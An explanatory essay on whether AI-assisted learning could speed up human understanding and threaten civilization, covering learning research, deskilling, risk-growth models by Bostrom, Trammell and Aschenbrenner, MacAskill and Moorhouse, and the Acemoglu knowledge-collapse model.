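# Could AI speed up human learning and understanding, and would that be a threat to civilization?

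## What faster learning would mean and what would make it a threat

AI-assisted learning means using artificial intelligence to acquire knowledge or skill. Today it mostly involves large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write essays and code, and explain a subject at whatever level the user asks for. Students adopted them quickly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that roughly one in eight conversations on one major assistant platform are for coursework.

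"Faster learning" can mean that a person masters existing knowledge in less time, or that a research community makes new discoveries in less time. AI might help with either. It might also give a laboratory a correct result that nobody there can explain. Whether that counts as learning depends on distinctions that psychologists and philosophers drew well before chatbots existed.

### Performance, learning and understanding

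Performance is how well someone does a task now, with whatever help is at hand. Learning is a lasting change in what they can do or explain without help. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that performance during practice is an unreliable guide to learning, since people can perform well but learn little, or perform poorly but learn a lot.

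Learning can happen without performance improving. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats that got no food for finding the end of a maze kept making many errors for ten days. They were still learning the maze during that time, and when food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start.

The reverse case is more relevant to AI. In 2007, Rohrer and Taylor had people practise calculating the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group did the problems in blocks of four of the same kind, and the other did them in shuffled order. The blocked group solved more problems during practice, but the shuffled group solved more a week later. A study that measured only performance during practice would have favoured blocking, the less effective method.

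One explanation that Soderstrom and Bjork review is a 1992 theory by Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, which distinguishes how firmly a memory is stored (storage strength) from how easily it comes to mind at the moment (retrieval strength). According to this theory, the more easily something comes to mind during practice, the less the practice adds to storage strength, so conditions that make practice easier tend to make it less useful. Fan applies the idea to AI, arguing that if recalling, checking and correcting are part of how a skill forms, an assistant that takes over those steps removes chances to learn along with the effort. This hypothesis has a sound basis in memory research, but it still needs to be tested on AI.

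Pan and Bjork (2020), in *Mental Model of Human Learning*, give two benchmarks for real learning. Retention is keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months and years. Transfer is applying it in situations unlike those the person trained in. A quiz straight after a lesson is weak evidence of either, because testing retention requires a delay and testing transfer requires a different task.

Learners are bad at telling the difference. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students rated cramming as more effective than spaced study, although hundreds of experiments favour spacing. In another study, most of the people who had just done better on painters whose work they had studied in mixed order still said they had learned more by studying one painter at a time.

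An invented example shows how homework marks and unassisted tests can rank the same students differently. Nadia and Tom are equally able, and each has twenty probability problems for homework. Nadia pastes hers into a chatbot, skims the solutions and hands in 18 right answers. Tom works alone, often gets stuck, goes back over his mistakes and hands in 11. Two weeks later both take an unassisted test of ten new problems, with no computer in the room. Nadia gets 3 right and Tom gets 7. Since they are equally able, the test result suggests that Nadia knows less than she would have without the chatbot.

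Tom may still not understand probability. Perhaps he has learned to multiply the two starting chances whenever a question contains the word "and". That works for two coin tosses but not for drawing two aces from one pack, where the answer is 4/52 × 3/51 because the first ace changes the odds on the second. Understanding here means being able to explain why something holds and to use it in new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that a person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, while knowing almost nothing about why, whereas understanding involves grasping how things depend on one another. It also describes the philosopher Henk de Regt's distinction between understanding and the feeling of understanding, which can occur on its own. A fluent explanation from a chatbot could easily give someone that feeling without the understanding.

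### Tutors, assistants and the work they take over

A general assistant is a chatbot or coding tool that gives a complete answer when asked. An AI tutor is a system configured to teach, usually by giving hints and questions instead of answers. Both can run on the same model, and the main difference may be a written instruction to withhold solutions.

Fan treats this as a spectrum, from delivering answers, through hints and feedback, to evaluating the learner's own attempt. She also separates what the system offers from what the learner does with it. A student might click through a tutor's hints until it gives the answer, or take a complete answer from an assistant and check every line. A school buying a product therefore can't rely on its label alone to know how students will use it.

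Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to a tool. Some offloading, such as writing a shopping list, causes little concern. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026), a paper about doctors who use diagnostic software, distinguishes offloading a step of reasoning, such as recalling or ranking possible diagnoses, from offloading the judgement of whether the result is any good. Losing that judgement looks more serious, since a doctor who still checks the software can catch its mistakes.

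Medical educators also have useful terms for the damage that offloading might do. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the practice. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) adds mis-skilling, which is acquiring a flawed skill that passes for real competence. The paper mentions a second-year resident whose AI-written clinical note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked.

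Deskilling would be easier to notice and undo than never-skilling. A deskilled doctor's work can be compared with their earlier record, but a trainee who never acquired the skill has no such record, so only a comparison with other trainees would reveal the gap. If Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's 1992 theory is right that storage strength never fades once a person has built it up, the deskilled doctor should also relearn the skill faster than a beginner would learn it. Similarly, a country whose experts were out of practice could retrain them, but a country whose experts retired before anyone replaced them would have to rebuild the skill from textbooks.

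### How a trial measures a gain in learning

In the example, Tom shows how Nadia would have done without the chatbot. Real students don't come in matched pairs, and those who choose to use AI may differ from the rest in ability, motivation or how late they started the assignment. A randomized trial deals with this by assigning the AI at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, so if one group later scores higher by more than luck would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

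Randomization prevents self-selection only in what the researchers randomized. Fan points out that several AI trials randomly assign access and then observe how people use it. If students who asked for explanations learn more than students who asked for answers, the gap may reflect differences between the students, because they chose how to use the AI.

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average:

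effect = (average score with AI − average score without AI) ÷ standard deviation of scores

Suppose the group without AI averages 60 marks, the group with AI averages 63, and the standard deviation (SD) is 12. The effect is 3/12, or 0.25 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a median student to about the 60th percentile. A gain of 0.07 SD moves the same student to about the 53rd. Some students can also gain a lot while others lose, which the average doesn't show.

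Detecting small effects requires large trials. Researchers need about 250 students in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25 SD by the usual statistical standard. For an effect of 0.07 SD they need about 3,200, and more if they randomize whole classrooms. Many studies are far too small. Fan cites a systematic review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum requirements.

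### Three routes to a threat, and a claim of protection

If AI changes how people learn, the change could threaten civilization in at least three ways. Evidence for one of them is mostly not evidence for the others.

On the first route, dangerous knowledge spreads faster. AI explains how to make a pathogen or break into a power grid just as it explains algebra, and more people become able to do great harm. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other tools available to them. The distinction between performance and learning matters little here, because someone who can build a weapon only with a chatbot's help can still build it. A small average gain could also matter. If a dangerous task needs ability three standard deviations above the mean, about 1,350 people in a million qualify. Raising everyone by 0.25 standard deviations increases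 that to about 2,980, assuming a bell curve and an equal gain for everyone. A classroom trial would establish neither assumption for weapons work. The argument depends on whether attackers are held back by a lack of know-how, rather than a lack of materials, equipment, practical skill or the wish to kill people, and on whether defenders gain more from the same tools.

The second route to a threat is the loss of human competence. People perform better with AI but learn less, until too few can do essential work when the AI fails, or check its work when it misleads them. Fan argues that this matters because, for two centuries, education was society's main way of recovering when technology displaced workers, as the next generation learned whatever the new economy needed. People have dropped plenty of skills before without disaster, and schools moved on to harder ones. But Fan says earlier machines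 took over lower-order mental work, whereas students now hand over much of the higher-order work too. She does not claim that AI has eroded skills across any population, and says existing measurements cannot settle whether it has. Even if it has, the loss would become dangerous only where people needed the missing skill and could not rely on machines to supply it.

Convergence is the third route. Individuals might all learn perfectly well and still come to think alike because they learn from the same few systems, so that a mistake in those systems becomes everybody's mistake. The term for a fall in the variety of ideas, styles or judgements across a group is homogenisation. Some arithmetic shows why it could matter. Take *n* people whose judgements are equally accurate and whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another. Pooling their judgements is worth as much as pooling this many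 independent ones:

effective number = 1 ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the opinions of a hundred of them is only about as accurate as averaging three opinions with unrelated errors. But societies don't correct their errors just by averaging opinions. One stubborn dissenter with a good experiment can be enough, and agreement on something true does no harm. Correction therefore depends on whether the dissenters survive and whether anyone listens to them.

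The routes can also reinforce each other. People who cannot work through a problem without help are less likely to notice an error that everyone shares.

The opposing claim is that faster understanding protects civilization. Researchers who understand a new disease sooner can treat it sooner, and a public that understands more should be harder to fool. This claim starts from much the same premise as the first route, that AI makes people more capable, but leads to the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion is right depends partly on differential progress, meaning whether protective knowledge advances faster than dangerous knowledge, and people disagree about which kinds of learning are protective.

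### What would make a harm civilizational

People call many things they dislike about technology "civilizational" threats, so the term needs a narrow definition. Here it means a harm wide enough, and hard enough to reverse, to endanger a civilization's survival or its ability to correct its own errors. The definition includes error correction because lost competence and converging thought could endanger a civilization without directly killing anyone.

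A proposed threat then has to pass three tests:

- Scale: does the harm reach most of a civilization, or a function that the rest depends on, such as food, power, medicine, research or government?
- Persistence: would it last for a generation or more if nobody made a special effort to end it?
- Difficulty of recovery: once people noticed, would they lack the knowledge, institutions or time to repair it?

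A loss can persist without being difficult to reverse. If most adults forgot how to do long division, the loss would be widespread and might last indefinitely, but a country that wanted the skill back could teach it in a term. A bad year of exam results fails all three tests. Losing everyone who could tell whether an AI-designed drug trial was sound might pass all three, depending on how fast new experts could train and who was left to train them.

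No single kind of evidence reaches an outcome of that size.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open about a society over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Whether a conclusion follows, and which premises carry the weight | How likely the premises are |
| Economic models | Where stated assumptions lead in the long run, including feedback between people | Whether real people behave as the assumptions require |
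| Randomized trials | What AI caused in one setting, usually over weeks or months | What happens when everyone has AI and schools and employers adapt |
| Records of deployed systems | What very large numbers of users ask for and receive | Whether those users learned anything |
| Surveys | What people believe and report about their own use | Whether they judge their own learning correctly |
| Publication data | How the pace and range of research change across whole fields | Whether AI caused the change, and whether anyone understands more |

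Fan wants researchers to close the gap between trials and usage records. Trials of AI and learning have had between a few dozen and about a thousand participants, mostly students and novices, and they measure what people can do afterwards without help. Usage records cover millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers, but don't measure this. Fan knows of no system that estimates, across a whole population, how sustained everyday use changes what learners can do without help. Long-term effects are also hard to study because ChatGPT is less than four years old, so no child has had it throughout school, and AI models change faster than students move through school. Anyone arguing for or against a civilizational threat therefore has to take the size of an effect from trials and its reach from usage records, then project its course over decades with a model whose assumptions neither source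 can confirm.

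## Arguments that faster understanding protects or endangers civilization

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer could help to destroy humanity. They were writing about cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs and genetic changes that improve memory and learning. Their argument depends only on knowledge growing faster, so it would apply equally to an effective AI tutor.

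### Cleverer people with the same morals

Persson and Savulescu reason roughly as follows:

1. Cognitive enhancement makes scientific knowledge grow faster.
2. Some of that knowledge gives people better means of killing on a huge scale.
3. A tiny minority would use those means if they could.
4. Causing mass harm is easier than preventing it, and the worst harm is irreversible.
5. People's morals are not improving fast enough to make up for this.

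Persson and Savulescu conclude that faster science makes matters worse in this respect "until effective means of moral enhancement are found and applied" (quoted in Fenton 2010, *The perils of failing to enhance*). Moral enhancement means making people more altruistic or just, perhaps with drugs, and they would make it compulsory if it worked. They think the growth of knowledge through traditional means such as education is also bad for us, but less so because it is slower.

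The argument depends heavily on its fourth step, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a hundred groups try to start a pandemic, and the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the authorities improve to 99.9%, it falls to about 10%. If the number of groups then rises to a thousand, it returns to 63%. So wider knowledge is dangerous when attackers multiply faster than defences improve. But an attack that gets through need not become a catastrophe, which weakens this step. Unlike a nuclear explosion, an outbreak can be contained after it starts, and doctors contain it better when they know more.

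Fenton first replies that moral enhancement would itself take a great deal of science, as Persson and Savulescu admit, so slowing science would delay the remedy. John Harris objected in 2011 that their proposal would also delay discoveries that save lives, and Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend his worry to moral enhancement itself. Persson and Savulescu could answer that governments already favour some fields over others, so they could fund research on altruism and hold back research on pathogens. That works for research budgets but less well for a memory-improving drug or an AI tutor, because either would help scientists in every field.

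Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of scientific progress. They compare it to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and say it would be "almost crazy" to enter. They consider the gain small because our quality of life is already high, but Fenton points out that this isn't true of people living with disease, disability or crop failure. Another problem with the comparison is that people accept small risks of death for modest gains whenever they drive to a restaurant. Persson and Savulescu need a reason to treat a risk to everybody differently from many separate risks to individuals. They have one, since nobody would be left to recover, but it isn't part of the lottery comparison.

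Her main counterexample is climate change. She says cognitive enhancement might produce scientists who find better energy sources and economists who can persuade politicians to use them, and that without it we will almost certainly not find a solution in time. That last claim is too strong, because engineers have made solar panels more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976 without enhancement. But new knowledge made the panels cheaper, so the example supports her broader point that ignorance can be dangerous too.

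Some critics deny that cognitive and moral enhancement can be separated. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, a reply to Persson and Savulescu, argues that making someone a better thinker partly requires aiming at certain moral goods. But the third step concerns a tiny minority, and even if education makes people kinder on average, a few educated people could still want to kill millions. Compulsory moral enhancement faces the same difficulty, because it would have to reach the people most determined to avoid it.

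The argument is therefore most worrying if everyone gains understanding. If only experts do, there are fewer potential attackers and they are easier to watch, although an expert attacker is also more capable than an amateur.

### An urn with a black ball in it

Persson and Savulescu worry about a general supply of better weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers the danger from a single invention. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it has no way to put a ball back.

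In his main illustration, anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, whereas real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the method secret. But he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Governments could have closed physics departments, but the expelled students would have tried to guess the secret, and before long any science student could have worked it out.

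Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
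- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is less severe than extinction, and survivors might rebuild.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. The fact that we haven't drawn a black ball so far proves little. If one major invention in a thousand were a black ball (the figure is invented), a civilization that had made 500 major inventions would still have a 61% chance of having drawn no black balls. But we would also expect the same record if the urn held none.

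The hypothesis also makes no claim about speed. If the urn holds a black ball, a fast civilization and a slow one will both draw it eventually, unless they stop drawing and give up the remaining white balls too. The outcome depends on the state of the world when the black ball is drawn. Drawing slowly gives governments longer to prepare, but drawing quickly might produce a defence sooner, and Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when protective technology becomes affordable. Someone who accepts the hypothesis could therefore still favour faster research, provided the defence came first.

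People can also use a black ball without understanding it. In the story about easy bombs, a physicist has to discover the method, but others then need only instructions to follow it, and a general assistant could supply those as well as the best tutor. Laboratory trials can test whether current AI helps novices with dangerous biology in this way.

Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive black balls of this kind would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. That might be as dangerous as some of the technologies it is meant to guard against, since a government with such power could suppress anyone who pointed out its mistakes. He also describes narrower measures, such as leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy the machines. These seem more promising where know-how has already spread, because they restrict materials and equipment.

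### Risk per year and risk per step

An argument for slowing down has to account for the dangers that continue in the meantime. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up the longer the world stays in some condition, from step risk, which comes from moving to a new one. An asteroid strike is a state risk because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit Earth.

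Bomb tests carry step risks. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that when the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb in the Pacific in 1954, its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Waiting a year would have made the test safer only if someone had used that time to find the mistake in the prediction.

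In an invented example with both kinds of risk, a civilization faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year until it has made ten dangerous discoveries, after which it is safe. Each discovery also carries a one-off risk of catastrophe. The ten discoveries take 200 years at a slow pace and 100 at a fast one.

| | Slow, 200 years | Fast and careful, 100 years | Fast and hasty, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
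| Background risk at 0.1% a year | 18% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Risk from ten discoveries | 9.6% (1% each) | 9.6% (1% each) | 18% (2% each) |
| Total risk | 26% | 18% | 26% |

Going faster halves the time at risk, which lowers the total risk by about eight percentage points. If haste also doubles the risk of each discovery, that reduction disappears. The two effects cancel exactly because of the numbers chosen. If the background risk were only 0.01% a year, raising the risk of each discovery from 1% to 1.1% would be enough to cancel the benefit of going faster.

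So the answer depends on whether preparation keeps up with discovery. Suppose people have twenty years between discoveries on the slow path and ten on the fast path. If making a discovery safe takes fifteen years of committee meetings and inspections, the fast path leaves too little time. If it takes a certain amount of research, and AI speeds up that research as much as everything else, people can be as careful on the fast path as on the slow one.

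The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI development, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, so in his model extra time is worthwhile only if it is used for safety research that reduces the risk. In his scenario, the strongest model would carry about 57 times the monthly risk that a regulator permits. Safety research would have to halve that risk about 5.8 times, and each halving takes 2.9 months of a laboratory's full computing power, for a total of about 17 months. If a rival would catch up after 30 months, and the regulator therefore allows only that long for all of development, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. It must be more productive than that once the laboratory also uses computing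 power to develop models. Gan took his assumptions from the judgements of a forecasting group, and says that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. His calculation is useful mainly for showing that people who disagree about pauses need to estimate that productivity.

### When growth brings safety

In the example with ten discoveries, the background risk ended once the discoveries were complete. If the risk never fell, making the discoveries faster could not save the civilization. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would bring a 50% chance of catastrophe within about 700 years, and would almost certainly cause one eventually.

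This idea underlies the best-developed argument for speed. Aschenbrenner published a first version in 2020, suggesting that humanity might be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the argument in two stages.

In their first model, the risk of catastrophe per year depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Write that risk as δ(*A*). Technology passes through every level once, so they can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

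total risk = ∫ [δ(*A*) ÷ speed of progress at *A*] d*A*

chance of surviving = e^(−total risk)

Speed is in the denominator because a civilization that moves twice as fast spends half as long at each level. If the total is finite, going faster lowers it. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of speed makes no difference. Stopping is the worst choice because the civilization then faces the risk at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world returning to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might fall, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

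This leaves open why the risk should ever decline, given that technology seems to have raised it so far. Their second model adds a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. A fraction *x* of what the economy could produce goes to consumption, and the yearly risk is

δ = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β, where β is greater than α and both are positive

New technology raises the risk, and lowering *x* reduces it. The condition on β and α means that a society becomes safer if it keeps its old standard of living and spends all its new wealth on safety. The society must also be willing to spend its wealth this way. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the planner at first spends nothing on safety while risk rises, and later spends so much that risk falls towards zero. Economists call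 this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used it to describe pollution. If the value falls too slowly, the risk doesn't decline fast enough and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

In one simulation, which sets today's risk to civilization at about 0.1% a year, civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is worth a lot if the whole future is at stake, but an added one-off risk of about 1.1% would cancel it. The case for a sudden leap therefore depends on confidence that the leap itself would add less risk than that.

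The result also holds only if everything relevant to safety speeds up together or adjusts as the planner's policy does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies don't speed up, so acceleration endangers civilization instead of protecting it. Dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time, and the policies reduce the risk on a fixed schedule, as (1 + *t*)^−2. If *k* is below 1, the total risk is finite and civilization may survive. If an acceleration pushes *k* above 1 and the policies keep to their schedule, the total risk becomes infinite and survival is impossible.

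For risks that come from making discoveries, they assume that the yearly risk depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without a policy response, going faster lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it above 1. The hasty civilization in the table has a ζ of 2, because doubling the pace doubled the risk of each discovery and so quadrupled the yearly risk. A good policy response widens the range of ζ for which going faster lowers total risk, because a planner facing more danger at once takes more precautions. Some of these, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, protect against many experiments at once.

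In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state more precisely that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite when the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. This is a good argument against stopping permanently, but it doesn't show that the present rate is too slow.

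According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, David Thorstad objected that the 2020 model made consumption the source of danger, when technology plausibly drives the worst risks. The 2024 version puts technology directly into the formula for risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. They are more cautious about the assumption that a planner sets policy optimally, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that real policy is far from optimal. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a lot, including the cost of regulations, but the estimate still gives little reason to think policy is optimal.

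In these models, wealth makes the planner willing to pay for safety, but nobody learns anything, and the planner is assumed to know what to buy. If machines made the discoveries and governments collected the tax revenue without understanding the dangers, civilization would still move through each level of technology faster, but it might spend the new money on the wrong protection.

### A century of discovery in a decade

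In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think something like this could happen soon. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the amount of research AI could do grows at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. AI contributes little at first. Once it contributes as much as human researchers do, which they think is likely within two decades, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

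They then estimate how much research it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. Discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, they calculate that research effort would have to grow 600-fold over the decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They conservatively forecast a ten-million-fold increase in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so they consider a century of progress in that decade more likely than not.

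This relies on trends continuing for a long time, and on intellectual work making up for a lack of physical work. Some of the trends have held up. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The second assumption is harder to defend, because adding researchers doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could provide a century's worth even if medicine did not advance. But such uneven progress would bring different risks. For example, AI might design new pathogens long before anyone had finished testing the vaccines, although attackers would also face delays because they need laboratories and materials.

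The last step in the argument is that people would have less time to respond to events. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times faster. Scientists discover fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. History would follow the same course if everything sped up equally, including thought, but human brains, elections and court cases would keep their usual pace. It would be as if technology advanced normally while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

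They claim that people in such a decade would have less time to understand important and irreversible decisions before making them, not that the decade would be worse than a slow century. This resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's bad case, in which technology speeds up but protective measures still take as long as before. Legislatures do seem to work this way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is also about machines that understand more, which makes it very different from that of Persson and Savulescu, who fear that people will learn too fast. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario people learn too slowly, and an AI that helped ministers and judges understand new technology would reduce the danger. Superintelligent advisers might tell them what to do, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some decisions will have to be made before anyone has built advisers that deserve such trust.

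Faster learning alone would not close the gap, though. Suppose a parliament takes 24 months to regulate a new technology: 6 to understand it and 18 to consult, draft and vote (these numbers are also invented). An AI tutor that made understanding ten times faster would cut the total to 18.6 months. If technology also moved ten times faster, parliament would have to finish in 2.4 months to keep up as well as it does now. Most of the remaining time is spent on procedure, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments start changing it now, by removing obstacles to using AI in their own work and by designing institutions for new problems before those problems arise.

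## Economic models in which AI erodes shared knowledge

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that machines will discover things faster than people can understand them. People could also fall behind because they stop learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how this could happen even if AI gave excellent advice and everyone used it sensibly. Their working paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. It concerns "agentic" AI, by which they mean systems that tailor recommendations to one person's situation.

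### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and context-specific knowledge about the case at hand. For example, a doctor has to know how diseases work and what is wrong with this patient. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who has more of the other. They also assume that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing alone, since a doctor who notices every symptom but doesn't understand disease can't choose a treatment.

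People gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own software, and if she publishes the solution, she also helps everyone who meets the bug later. Almost all of her reward comes from the repair, so she ignores her contribution to general knowledge when deciding how hard to work, even though the community depends on thousands of such contributions.

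AI advice replaces the part of her work that brings the reward. In simple form:

benefit of effort = value of a good decision × chance that her general knowledge is right × increase in the chance that she understands her own case

Suppose a person's general knowledge is right 90% of the time, and working on a problem raises her chance of understanding it from 50% to 80%. If a good decision requires both, her effort makes one 27 percentage points more likely (0.9 × 30). If AI advice already gives her a 90% chance of understanding the problem, and her own work would raise that only to 94%, effort adds just 3.6 points, so she will sensibly do less of it. Even without AI, effort would add only 13.5 points if her general knowledge were right 45% of the time. Poor general knowledge therefore discourages people from learning, which makes general knowledge worse.

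### How the stock runs down

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and markets change. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of it by the precision of the community's best estimate, and write:

1 ÷ next stock = 1 ÷ (present stock + new knowledge from effort) + amount by which the world changes

Even if people knew everything today, they would become uncertain as the world changed, so they have to keep learning just to stay as well informed as they are now.

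A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can follow. The stock, *K*, starts at 100. In each period a fifth of it goes out of date, and people add:

new knowledge = *s* × 25 × *K*² ÷ (*K*² + 2,500)

Here *s* is the share of their usual effort that people still make once they have AI. Under the rest of the formula, people contribute more when *K* is high, up to a limit. Without AI, *s* is 1, and a community at 100 loses 20 points and adds 20.

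| Period | No AI | AI cuts effort by 10% | AI cuts effort by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 92 | 63 |
| 10 | 100 | 88 | 42 |
| 20 | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| Eventually | 100 | 82 | 0 |

After the 10% cut, the stock falls moderately and then stabilizes. But if AI cuts effort by more than 20%, contributions are too small to offset decay at any level of *K*, and the stock falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this outcome knowledge collapse. In their model, the size of the cut depends on the AI's accuracy. If people reduce their effort strongly enough in response to more accurate AI, there is a level of accuracy beyond which general knowledge eventually vanishes, however much the community had at first.

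Whether the community recovers depends on when the AI is withdrawn. In the example, a community with less than 25 points of general knowledge slides to zero even without AI, because people who know so little gain too little from learning. Withdrawing the AI in period 10 would let the stock climb back to 100, but recovery becomes impossible in period 16, so withdrawing it in period 20 would be too late. Acemoglu and colleagues don't specify how long a period lasts. Period 16 would be 16 years away if a period is a year and about 400 if it is a generation.

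### Why better advice can leave people worse off

In the long run, welfare in the model first rises with AI accuracy and then falls. Early improvements help a lot because people who often misjudged their own situation now get it right, but later ones help less because there is little left to correct. Meanwhile, the damage from lost general knowledge grows, because each further loss matters more when less is left. Beyond the level of accuracy where the two effects are equal, better advice makes people worse off, and with extremely accurate AI, welfare falls to zero.

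That extreme result depends on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, which seems too strong. A patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. Somebody had to know pharmacology before an AI could recommend the pill, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI depends on human discoveries. But their equations hold the AI's accuracy fixed while general knowledge disappears, so its advice becomes useless only because users have no general knowledge to combine it with.

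In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) say the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will get worse as general knowledge erodes. This would be worth testing, but the original equations don't predict it. If AI advice stayed good for decades while people learned less, that would count against Kallel and El Louadi's version but not against the original.

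### A moratorium, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-phase policy. A regulator first blocks all agentic recommendations, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild the stock of shared knowledge. It then allows the recommendations again but permanently limits their accuracy, by adding random errors if necessary.

The simplified example shows why a cap might not be enough. With AI that cuts effort by 10%, the stock recovers only if it starts above about 30 points, compared with 25 without AI. A community at 27 would keep declining under a cap that allowed this AI, but it would recover under a complete ban and could lift the ban after passing 30. A community at 60 could start with the cap. A community at 20 would not recover under either policy.

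The MIT Stone Center's summary for policymakers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), states that a two-phase policy, which includes a moratorium, is generally necessary. In the underlying paper's model, however, the moratorium is unnecessary if the stock of shared knowledge is still high enough. Nobody has measured that stock, so the model gives no reason to think a moratorium is needed now.

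The model also understates the harm from the moratorium. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, in which any finite period has no weight. The harm during a fifty-year moratorium would therefore not count, even if patients received worse advice throughout.

The cap would be hard to set. In the version of the model where collapse can occur, the best accuracy for a very large community is at least 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse. A regulator who overestimated the dangerous level by a quarter could therefore trigger collapse while aiming for the best level. Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer wants to make its product worse, and that countries would have to agree on limits and check that others complied. They think rules for particular professions would be easier.

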